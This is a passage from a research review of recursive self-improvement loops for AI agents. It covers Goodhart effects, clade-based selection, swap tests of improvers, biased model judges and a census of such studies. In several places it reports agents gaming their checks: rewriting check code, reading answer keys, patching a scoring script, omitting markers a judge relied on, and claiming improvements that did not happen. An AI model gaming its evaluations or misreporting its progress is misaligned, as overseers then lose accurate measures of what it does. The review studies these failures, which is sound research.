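They found that the proxy score was a better measure. When they plotted gold scores against it, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning followed similar curves, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. The operators of a self-improvement loop could do the same by auditing some saved versions and plotting their audit scores against their selection scores. This would show a peak only after the loop had passed it, but they could then go back to an earlier version.

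Even with a measure of distance, the formulas might not fit a self-improvement loop. They describe answers scored by a learned judge, whose errors change gradually, whereas most coding loops use test suites as judges, and a harness edit can change behaviour abruptly. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to break down once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the agents in the section on self-modification can at least rewrite the code that checks them and read answer keys. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs small steps and a known angle, so its most useful lesson for such a loop may be that a flattening selection score is a reason to run an audit.

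The tail results require only candidates and scores, so they carry over more easily. But they assume that every candidate comes from the same population, while a loop draws each batch from the latest winner. The power-law theorems also don't strictly apply to a score out of 100 that counts solved tasks, because its error can't exceed 100 points. They fit open-ended scores better, such as the speed-ups that Sakana AI had to correct. But a capped score can show the same pattern on a smaller scale if most errors are minor and a rare exploit earns full marks.

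Moser and colleagues' construction carries over most directly to self-improvement loops, because their agents are already programs and their gate is a benchmark with a cut-off. A limit on tokens or money would create the same blind spot. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests. An agent that can read its own loop's code might well find that schedule in it.

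## Does a higher benchmark score make a system better at improving itself?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself, because it improves itself by editing code. The loop is recursive only if this assumption holds. If agents with higher scores are no better at modifying themselves, the loop is an ordinary search, and we would expect progress to slow as the easy changes run out. If they are better at it, each round can make the next one more productive.

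### How a score and an ability come apart

In general, coding agents that score higher on benchmarks are probably also better at improving themselves, because both tasks depend on the same skills. A strong programmer reads unfamiliar code accurately, edits it without breaking other parts, and notices when a change has failed. Those skills help an agent fix a bug in Django and rewrite its own harness.

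A self-improvement loop repeatedly changes one agent and keeps the changes that raise its score, rather than choosing among coding agents in general. Some of those changes don't add to general skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool for replacing a single passage in a file probably helped it both solve benchmark tasks and edit its own code, while a note in the prompt about how Django arranges its test files would help only with the benchmark. This is causal Goodhart, since a higher score often accompanies better self-editing but does not cause it.

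A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent's score is its general skill plus its gains from benchmark-specific tricks, and its ability to improve itself is the same general skill plus a self-editing skill. All three vary independently. Among agents that different teams have built on different language models, general skill might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the gains from tricks and the self-editing skill 3 points each. The correlation between score and ability to improve is then 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92.

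The agents in one archive all run on the same frozen model, so their general skill might vary by only 2 points. If benchmark-specific tricks and the knack for self-editing each still vary by 3, the correlation between benchmark score and self-improvement ability falls to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. The benchmark hasn't changed, but general skill is no longer the main difference between the candidates. The way a loop generates proposals can weaken the link further. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each proposal starts from a benchmark task that the parent failed, which favours tricks, and no step tests the knack for self-editing.

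The same mismatch can cause a loop to pass over the agents that are best at improving themselves. For example, an edit that makes an agent keep clearer records of its failures might help with every later self-modification without raising its current score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this mismatch and to build a loop that allows for it. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. In a tree of self-modifying agents, an agent's clade is the agent and every version descended from it.

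An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected performance, at the end of the run, of the best agent in its clade (the agent and its descendants). This value is unknown during the run, so the program estimates it as the success rate over all benchmark attempts in the clade. If an agent passes 4 tasks out of 10, and its two children pass 6 out of 10 and 14 out of 20, the estimate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, even though the agent itself scored 40%.

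The program chooses the next parent by drawing a random number for each agent from a probability distribution based on its pooled record. The agent with the highest number produces a child. The distribution is wide when the record is short, so a little-tested agent is sometimes chosen. The distribution narrows as the budget runs out, so the last rounds go mostly to the agents with the best records.

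The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates tests differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. At that rate, 800 tests support about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were given 60 tests.

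Wang and colleagues prove that a loop with access to the true clade-metaproductivity could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that trials are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every self-modification uses the same amount. An actual loop has only the pooled estimate of clade-metaproductivity, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that the loop will match the Gödel machine.

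### The correlations

After each run, Wang and colleagues found the best average score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They compared it with the number that each method uses to rank agents. That number is the agent's own benchmark score for the Darwin Gödel Machine and an older system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and the pooled estimate for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They removed the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant from the pooled estimate, so that it didn't include the score it was meant to predict.

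| Ranking method | 60 SWE-bench tasks, weighted | 60 SWE-bench tasks, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (pooled clade record) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more test results. An agent's own score correlates with its best descendant's score at between 0.27 and 0.44, so it accounts for roughly 8% to 20% of the variation in that score. The pooled record does better in every column, although its lead is small in the unweighted SWE-bench figures.

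Some of this weakness may be noise. A score of 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and agents in the same tree may not differ by much more than that. If so, luck alone would hide much of the relationship between an agent's score and its descendants' results. This would be regressional Goodhart, and pooling descendants' results would reduce it even if all agents were equally good at improving themselves. Pooling also benefits from hindsight, because a new agent has no descendants and the program can judge it only by its own results.

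Inheritance pushes the correlation the other way. A child starts with its parent's code, so a high-scoring parent tends to have high-scoring children even if its edits are poor. If one agent scores 50% and its children score 51%, while another scores 30% and its children score 45%, the clade measure ranks the first agent higher, although the second made much better changes. A benchmark trick that every descendant inherits has a similar effect, because it raises both the parent's score and its descendants' scores.

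### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained

Wang and colleagues started all three methods from the same agent and allowed each up to 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1% and SICA 25.4%.

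The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, and probably two more Polyglot tasks, because the percentages match 18 and 16 solved out of 59. Luck could easily produce leads of that size. The saving in computing time is harder to attribute to luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. But the two systems also differ in how they rank agents, allocate tests and schedule work in parallel, so this comparison doesn't show that the clade measure produced the whole advantage.

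In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 wrote the self-modifications, but the agent ran on the cheaper GPT-5 mini during testing. This also complicates the link between benchmark score and self-improvement, because the score measured the agent's code running on a weaker model than the one that modified it.

A longer run, with 8,000 tests over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. If the two benchmarks are comparable, about two thirds of the gain transferred. Chen and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from another group's study of a rival system, in which a harness evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

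Scores on the 60 tasks have since risen much further. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system at 78.3%, but that system uses a different language model, so its score provides little evidence about how best to rank agents.

### Better improvers or easier starting points?

Even a perfect measurement of what an agent's descendants achieved would not show whether the agent had become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues split a self-improving system into its improver and its solver state, which is everything else in the system. The expected gain in a round depends on both, but a run pairs each improver only with the state that existed at the time. When gains grow, the improver may have become better, or the system may have reached a state that is easier to improve.

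They illustrate this with two states, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 starting from A and 0.8 starting from B. If a run happens to pair an earlier improver with A and a later one with B, the later improver looks eight times as good, although the two are equally able. A could be an agent that fails for dozens of unrelated reasons, and B a competent agent with a single formatting fault that ruins every answer.

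The table sets their example beside a rival explanation, in which the improver makes all the difference and the state makes none.

| Pairing | Does the run include it? | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver, state A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Earlier improver, state B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Later improver, state A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Later improver, state B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

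The explanations give the same predictions for both pairings included in the run, but different predictions for both pairings it leaves out. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state always determines the improver, no number of additional runs can distinguish the explanations, whatever the starting points. Matching the two states' scores doesn't help either, since A and B already have the same score.

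Score gains can also understate how good a system is at improving itself. As the system approaches the highest score it can reach, its gains shrink even if its improver is getting better.

The proof assumes that researchers could in principle detach an improver and apply it to any state, and that each state always has the same improver. Real loops involve chance, so two runs might reach the same state with different improvers. But a loop that edits its improver only through its own accepted changes comes close to the case in the proof.

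A common control is to run the loop again with the improver frozen. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It usually doesn't show which improver is better, because the two runs soon contain different systems and their improvers are no longer working on the same problem.

### Swapping the improvers

The direct test is to make identical copies of one system, have an earlier improver work on one copy and a later improver on another with the same budget, and audit the results. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. The copies have to be identical because two different systems with equal scores could differ in the way A and B do.

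One census includes 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of them claim to have produced a better improver. Of these 26, 23 report a related comparison, and the result favours the new process in 22. Only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Another 3 used the same starting point without stating that the budgets matched, 7 compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and 9 made other comparisons, such as freezing an evaluator that would normally adapt.

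The clearest positive result comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its system can write new training data, edit the harness or retrain the model's weights. A scheduling agent decides the order of these operations and rewrites the policy that each one follows, and another agent revises the scheduling policy after each improvement cycle. The model being improved fills all these roles, so the gains do not depend on a stronger model.

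For the swap test, Chen and colleagues made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated one, using equal budgets and sealed data splits. They report that the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. The 2.3-point difference is almost half the original improver's gain, but its reliability depends on how much two runs of the same improver would differ. A single comparison also doesn't show whether the next update would help as much.

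*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* had a mixed result. It scores an improver by the average quality of the programs it produces for other tasks, which measures the ability to improve programs much more directly than a bug-fixing score does. But the paper warns that getting better at improving other programs may not make an improver better at rewriting itself.

The researchers tested each round's improver on new instances of one task, finding a hidden rule in noisy data. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. The loop chose each new improver by its average score on that task, so lucky scores could have contributed to the decline, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

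One of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs then beat the original on all five new tasks without further tuning. Scores rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic puzzle but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about where to place facilities. The model saw neither these tasks nor the one that the loop selected on while it was rewriting the improver, so it had little opportunity to write benchmark-specific tricks on purpose.

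The other two matched tests both favoured the later improver. Sivia, a system that learns to draw, applied its initial and its learned updating procedures to the same skill, and the learned one did better. In MASS, where one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser, a model trained for one round was a better optimiser than its predecessor. But model judges graded the gains in MASS, and its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

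### AIDE² and the price of an answer

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* presents AIDE², a system that selects agents by their scores on research tasks. One family of these tasks is improving the prompts and context management of other agents, which is very similar to an improver's work. We would therefore expect a stronger causal link between score and improving ability than for bug reports.

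The researchers then tested whether one of the evolved agents could run the loop better than the agent that had produced it, which human engineers had developed over two years. In three separate runs of 50 steps, each agent improved a copy of the same starting agent. The evolved agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The evolved agent's average levelled off after about 20 steps and the human-built agent's after about 40, which hints that the evolved agent works faster, but the researchers call the whole comparison inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They do not claim to have produced a better improver, so AIDE² is not one of the 26 studies.

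The original run of AIDE² had also finished near this level, at 0.778. Both improvers may have had little room left to raise their scores on these tasks, which would have made even a real difference between them hard to see. The final scores are also selection scores, and the researchers say that a firm answer would need more runs and an external audit of every final agent, which would be prohibitively expensive.

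### How well does the score predict improving ability?

On this evidence, a benchmark score only weakly predicts an agent's ability to improve itself. It can screen out agents that cannot edit code at all, but it ranks the rest poorly. The correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 are the only direct measurements here. The true relationship could be stronger, because test noise lowers these correlations, or weaker, because inheritance raises them.

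The swap tests suggest that improvers can get better, at least from some starting points and with a capable model, but they do not show that selecting on task scores causes the improvement. MetaRSI updates its improver through a separate process that revises how the loop works, and STOP selects directly on how well an improver improves other programs. The studies that claimed a better improver are also likely to be those whose comparisons came out well.

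None of these studies directly tested Zhang and colleagues' assumption. Researchers could do so by having perhaps 20 agents with different scores from one archive each make 10 separate edits to copies of the same agent, then checking whether the higher scorers' edits produced larger audited gains. With 60 tasks per edited copy, the experiment would need 12,000 tests, 1.5 times as many as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used in its longest run.

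## What happens when the loop also shapes its own judge?

A self-improving loop can change its improver and its evaluator as well as its product. A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine stopped writing the markers that a check relied on, and so defeated a judge that was supposed to stay fixed. Other loops use a model as the judge, usually because nobody has written tests for the task. Chen and colleagues found that 34 of the 90 studies in their census of recursively self-improving systems rely at least partly on a model's judgement to steer the loop. In 14, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

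### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to satisfy its own judgement. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and marked every answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. An audit compared the model's final answers to 1,319 other problems with the official solutions, which never appeared in a prompt or in the training.

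Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20. To test whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more convincing, Zhou scored both generations of answers with the original, untrained judge. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had changed. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, with everything else the same, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

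The size of the gap depends on Zhou's choice to keep accuracy deliberately low by making the model answer without showing its working. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Here that ceiling was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, the ceiling fell to 16 points and the gap was 8.6. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered truthfully, the judge slightly understated its performance. The effect is therefore largest where the system is weakest, which is also where a self-improvement loop has the most to gain. It isn't inevitable even there, since two of five runs with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, showed no inflation.

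Telling the judge to recompute each answer did little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut that figure to 1.2%. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the answer it was grading. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

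The remedy also relied on a judge much better than the system it graded. The judge solved 93% of these problems when it worked them out, while the answers it graded came from the same model without any working. If the judge and system in a loop had the same abilities, they would tend to fail on the same problems. Zhou found a hint of this in programming tasks, where a very small model judged slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first.

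### An auditor with the same blind spots

Chen and colleagues show how far an audit by another model, an obvious safeguard, can mislead. They divide the judge's error into noise and a systematic bias, b, such as one towards long or plausible answers. The auditor shares a fraction λ of that bias. If λ is 0, the auditor's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and if λ is 1, it is in effect the same judge.

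The audit score is then true performance plus λb, plus noise that averages zero. Subtracting the score at the start of the run from the score at the end gives

audited gain = true gain + λ × (growth in b).

A bias that stays constant cancels out. Only its growth matters, and selection against the judge tends to make it grow.

Suppose a loop improves an agent that answers customers' letters, and the judge's score rises from 60 to 80. Of those 20 points, 8 are real and 12 come from the agent learning to write in a style the judge overrates. An auditor with λ = 0.5 counts half of those 12 points, so it measures a gain of 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 14 points, which is 6 more than the real gain. The transfer ratio then appears to be 14/20 = 0.7, when it is actually 8/20 = 0.4.

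The audited gain alone isn't enough to estimate λ, the share of the judge's error that the auditor inherits. A judged gain of 20 and an audited gain of 14 could mean that all 14 points are real and the auditor is unbiased, or that only 2 are real and λ is two thirds. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are independent of the judge's, such as a test that runs the code, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled cases.

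Zhou had such a reference, and four other judges scored the same answers. Accuracy barely moved, so nearly all of any rise in a judge's pass rate is growth in bias, which allows a rough estimate of λ. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates in one training run and the average accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in pass rate | Rough λ |
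|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% | 20 points | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 19 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points | 0.3 |

All of the judges would have reported progress where there was none. Judges from other model families shared less of the bias than larger models from the same family, so choosing an unrelated auditor helps. However, Llama still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

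Combining judges did not solve the problem either. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three agreed passed 55% of wrong answers after training, up from 44%. When Zhou trained the model against that panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger judge not used in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

### Criterion drift

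When the judge changes during a run, scores from different rounds are also no longer on one scale, a problem Chen and colleagues call criterion drift. Suppose the first round's judge gives an agent 60 and the fifth round's judge gives its descendant 70. If the later judge would have given the original agent 69, the descendant has gained one point by the new standard, and the other nine come from a more lenient judge. A stricter judge could hide real progress. Rescoring old versions with the newest judge puts all the scores on one scale, but that judge may by then favour the current agent's style.

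Checking every new judge against the same labelled examples limits the drift, but a judge can sometimes do better on this check without assessing the work. The loop that kept an empty scoring guide in Wahi's report was tuning its judge against fixed reference scores. The empty guide produced a constant 3, which was closer to those scores than the ones the judge gave when it actually rated the work. The reference scores may also come partly from a model. In that benchmark, engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers labelled the other 39.

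### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a loop whose judges evolve under such a check. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but each version in its archive contains both an agent that does the task and a judge. A coder is paired with a code reviewer, a writer of scientific papers with a paper reviewer, and a prover of Olympiad problems with a proof grader.

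The run is divided into epochs, each with one frozen judge that scores all the agents. At the end of an epoch, the system tests the current judge and rivals from the archive on a fixed set of labelled cases, such as real papers with their accept or reject decisions, or proofs that people have graded. A rival takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible range, is higher than the current judge's. To avoid comparing scores from different judges, the system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge and rescores old agents when the search returns to them.

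The main comparison is with the same kind of search using frozen judges.

| Task | Evolving judge | Frozen judge | Who scored the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% | Executable tests |
| Polyglot, short programming tasks | 71.7% | 69.9% | Executable tests |
| Papers accepted | 40.5% | 21.8% | Four model reviewers |
| Proofs, marked from 0 to 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 | Three model graders |

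The coding results are the easiest to trust, because tests scored them and the evolving reviewer only supplemented tests during the search. But the lead is small, at two tasks out of 28 on DeepSWE and three out of 166 on Polyglot.

The gain in paper writing is much larger, but one of the four reviewers on the panel came from the system's own run. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are about 44% and 26%, so most of the lead remains. Its meaning is less clear, because the other three reviewers accepted 5%, 40% and 86% of the same papers, and no human read any of them. If all three are biased towards a certain kind of machine-written paper, the shared-error result applies.

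The system's own grader made more difference in proof writing. The evolved prover scored 4.33, against 4.07 for a pipeline that human engineers had built for Olympiad problems. With the system's own grader removed from the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. These averages imply that this grader scored the evolved prover almost a full point higher than the pipeline, while the other two graders scored them about equally on average. The system's grader may be the better judge, since it agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs. But it had also shaped the prover it was grading, so its scores are weak evidence that the proofs are better. The standard errors are around 0.4 points, so neither comparison settles which prover is stronger. Without the system's grader, the evolved prover still scored higher than the prover from the frozen search, by 4.03 to 3.60.

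Iacob and colleagues' check compares judges against a fixed reference. As Chen and colleagues point out, such a reference makes successive judges comparable, but not the papers and proofs those judges score. The check also tests each judge on ordinary work, whereas the loop will use it on work that the search has optimised to please a judge.

To deal with this, the system collects the generated papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer from the frozen search had accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The resulting reviewer accepts both at about 30%, but it is less accurate on human papers (80%, against 84% for the reviewer it replaced). Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, which nobody measured.

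### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent that works unattended for days may also decide for itself whether each change was an improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator counted sign-ups among artificial users, based on features such as the number of steps and page size. Before every run, the researchers checked that the agent had no network route to the simulator.

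The agent made one change per cycle for six cycles, and Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. In the first, the agent's own claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model read the edited files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject changes by default. In the third, a change was kept only if simulated sign-ups rose. They ran each version three times.

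| Who decides | Accepted changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The sign-up count | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the count stayed level or fell. Every run still finished well above the starting average of 33.3, because the first change usually fixed something obvious. After that, the agent that judged itself kept adding sensible-sounding features, such as customer quotes, that made the page worse. The stronger model blocked many of these, but it also rejected 38% of the real improvements.

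A second task supports Park and Choi's view that the stronger model lacked information, not skill. Success in this task meant meeting five written requirements that anyone could check from the files. The same judge accepted no useless changes, while the self-judging agent still accepted them half the time.

The remedy is to accept a change only if it passes an outside measurement. When the agent was told only whether its change had passed, and not its grade, it still reached 110.0 sign-ups. The benefit therefore seems to come from the pass/fail check rather than from detailed feedback, although three runs can't rule out a modest effect from the detail.

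This is a small pilot, and Park and Choi chose the simulator's formula, which no one could have learned from reading the files. They reply that experts' plausible ideas often fail in real online experiments too. They also changed their measure of error after writing their plan, which had counted only changes with exactly zero effect. By the original measure, all three arrangements score zero, because the unhelpful changes did harm. They disclose the switch, and including harmful changes seems the better definition. They describe a similar pattern in a real web service, where an agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated while visits and sign-ups stayed flat.

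The outside measurement was still a proxy. The agent once removed the email confirmation step, and sign-ups rose. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might well have rejected it too.

### Should the judge evolve or stay fixed?

The case for evolving judges is that a fixed one stops being informative. In one of Iacob and colleagues' ablations, a frozen reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the loop could no longer tell better papers from worse ones. The frozen reviewer agreed with human decisions on 78% of labelled papers, compared with 95% (±10 points) for the evolved one. In a similar test on proofs, the prover scored 3.60 with evolving judges and 2.64 without, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily.

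In Gao and colleagues' formula for refreshed reward models, each new judge likewise extends how far a system can safely be optimised. But the formula assumes that each refresh uses new human judgements of the system's latest output. A judge that evolves against the same labelled set adds no new information about that output, so the formula doesn't imply the same benefit. Repeatedly selecting judges on one set of about 100 labelled cases also risks the winner's curse, this time in the choice of judge.

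A frozen judge keeps scores comparable over the whole run, and an auditor has to find its faults only once. Freezing works well when the judge is a test suite that covers the task. It offers little protection when the judge is a model with blind spots. In Zhou's work, for example, maths answers earned inflated scores from a judge that never changed.

Wahi proposes denying the judge the final say. In his loops, a model reviews each proposed edit, but mechanical checks can reject edits the model approves, and the model can't overrule them. The loop keeps an approved edit only if the measured pass rate does not fall. He concedes that the reviewing model can be gamed too, because the optimiser remembers its objections and may learn to satisfy it instead of fixing the fault. The approach also needs checks that are relevant to the goal, and paper writing has few of those.

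## How often do gains inside the loop hold up outside it?

Luck, gaming and biased judges can each lift a selection score above true performance, but individual cases don't show how often that happens. The broadest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who examined 114 studies and found 24 in which the researchers' own experiments showed a gain shrinking or disappearing outside the loop. These counts don't give a failure rate, because most of the studies did not publish the pair of scores needed to reveal a gap.

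### What the census counted

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2026 for papers whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They excluded surveys, theory, benchmarks and designs that nobody had run, and kept 114 studies that ran a loop, tested the result and claimed an improvement. Studies of loops that failed were not excluded. In 90 of the 114 (the core studies), the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

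The 24 studies with a gap fall into four groups.

| What the audit showed | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It disagreed with the selection score about the same systems | 11 | In MASS, grades from model judges rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests slipped from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1 |
| The gain was smaller, or did not carry over to a different kind of task | 5 | Further training kept an agent's score on one command-line benchmark but cost it 2.4 to 3.0 points on three related ones |
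| The gain reversed in later rounds, or did not recur in other runs | 7 | A system that prepares training data did best after two rounds, and its finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the next |
| Something had compromised the audit itself | 1 | The evolved agent in AIDE² patched a scoring script |

Of the 90 core studies, 64 do not report an audit alongside the selection scores, so they could not have shown a gap. Of the other 26, 22 (85%) report a gap. That share is probably too high for loops in general, because researchers who notice a gap have a reason to print both scores. In six of the 22, the gap is in a competing method, a weakened version of the researchers' own method, or a candidate they did not adopt, and such gaps often make the finished method look better. Excluding those six and the compromised audit, 15 of the 26 studies report a gap in the method they propose.

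A gap also doesn't mean the loop failed, since the census counts a gap even when the gains shrank but remained substantial. Researchers report a positive overall result in 83 of the 90 core studies, and 54 studies tested on tasks that played no part in selection, so at least 47 had both a positive overall result and a test of this kind.

The coding of the papers adds uncertainty. An AI assistant read the papers and proposed every code. A human coder then independently coded a random sample of 30, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. The assistant and the human agreed on whether a study reported a gap for 70% of the sample, only modestly better than chance. Nobody double-checked the sorting into four groups. The assistant also seems to have overcounted independent testing. It credited 64% of the studies outside the sample with tests on untouched tasks,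 compared with a corrected figure of 41% inside the sample, so the count of 47 is probably too high. The search also missed loops described without the phrase, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The census is therefore better as a source of cases than as a source of rates.

### Loops that improved only by their own measure

The clearest case is the robot from the first section, which Jiaming Wang studied and Chen and colleagues describe. Over 123 rounds, the loop kept a change to the robot's skills only if it passed replays, paired trials on new scenes and a held-out task. These tests are much stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, yet the robot never completed its target task.

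One test shows how that could happen. The test used a sphere to check whether the robot had reached its goal position, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. This passed the test but presumably left the robot badly placed for its next step. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

The robot never completed the target task, so the measured transfer ratio is zero. But this measure counts only complete successes, so a robot that had learned nine steps out of ten would score the same as one that had learned nothing. The case still shows that adding a held-out task to the gate is not enough, because the loop passed the gate without getting the robot to do the target task.

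A-Evolve-Training, a system that automates the later stages of training a 30-billion-parameter language model, stalled in a similar way. It used a public leaderboard inside its loop, and its development score reached record highs while the external target did not move. Its developers do not present the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement. A leaderboard run by somebody else is no longer an outside check once a loop uses it to choose between versions.

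### Gains that shrank

ECG-RSI, a loop for models that interpret electrocardiograms, is a milder case than its place in the census suggests. Over three rounds, the error rate on the cases that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. Chen and colleagues report successive gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks, though scores on three of the seven fell in the last round.

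These gains add up to 16.5 points, while the error rate fell by 18.3 points. If the two sets of points are comparable and cover the same rounds, the transfer ratio for the whole run is about 0.9. Nearly all of the outside gain came in the first two rounds. It then nearly stopped, perhaps because the loop was overfitting or perhaps because it had run out of easy improvements. To tell which, we would need to know whether the error rate was still falling quickly in the third round.

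The gap is larger for coding agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and changes how the agent decides what to edit. Earlier systems show the agent one failed task at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task beside that of an agent from another branch of the family tree.

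Comparing failures is meant to find faults that matter in general. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent has many separate capabilities, each either right or wrong, and solves a task only if every capability the task needs is right. Suppose a failed task needs five capabilities, one of which is faulty. An editor who sees only that failure has five capabilities to choose from. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two capabilities, the editor has two to choose from, and a random guess is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that sound comparisons always help in this model. Their simulations assume various sizes for the advantage, so they show how much a given advantage would speed up the search, not how large it is for a real agent. The model also cannot predict how much of a gain will transfer, because every repaired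 capability in it is genuine and none is a benchmark-specific trick.

On Polyglot, the evolved Mendel harness raised a Qwen model's score from 50.8% to 93.3% (Chen and colleagues give 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided the search). Without further changes, it gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, about 0.24 and 0.31 of its Polyglot gain. The baseline, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's harness, lost ground on SWE-bench Pro, so the Mendel harness did much better there than the method it builds on.

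Liu and colleagues note that the 93.3% exceeds the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model. The comparison favours the evolved agent, because the search had selected its harness on Polyglot tasks. They also moved the harness to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored 96.9% on Polyglot. This suggests that the harness does not depend on the model that evolved it, but it provides little evidence about other tasks, because the benchmark was the same.

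### The same search with and without restraints

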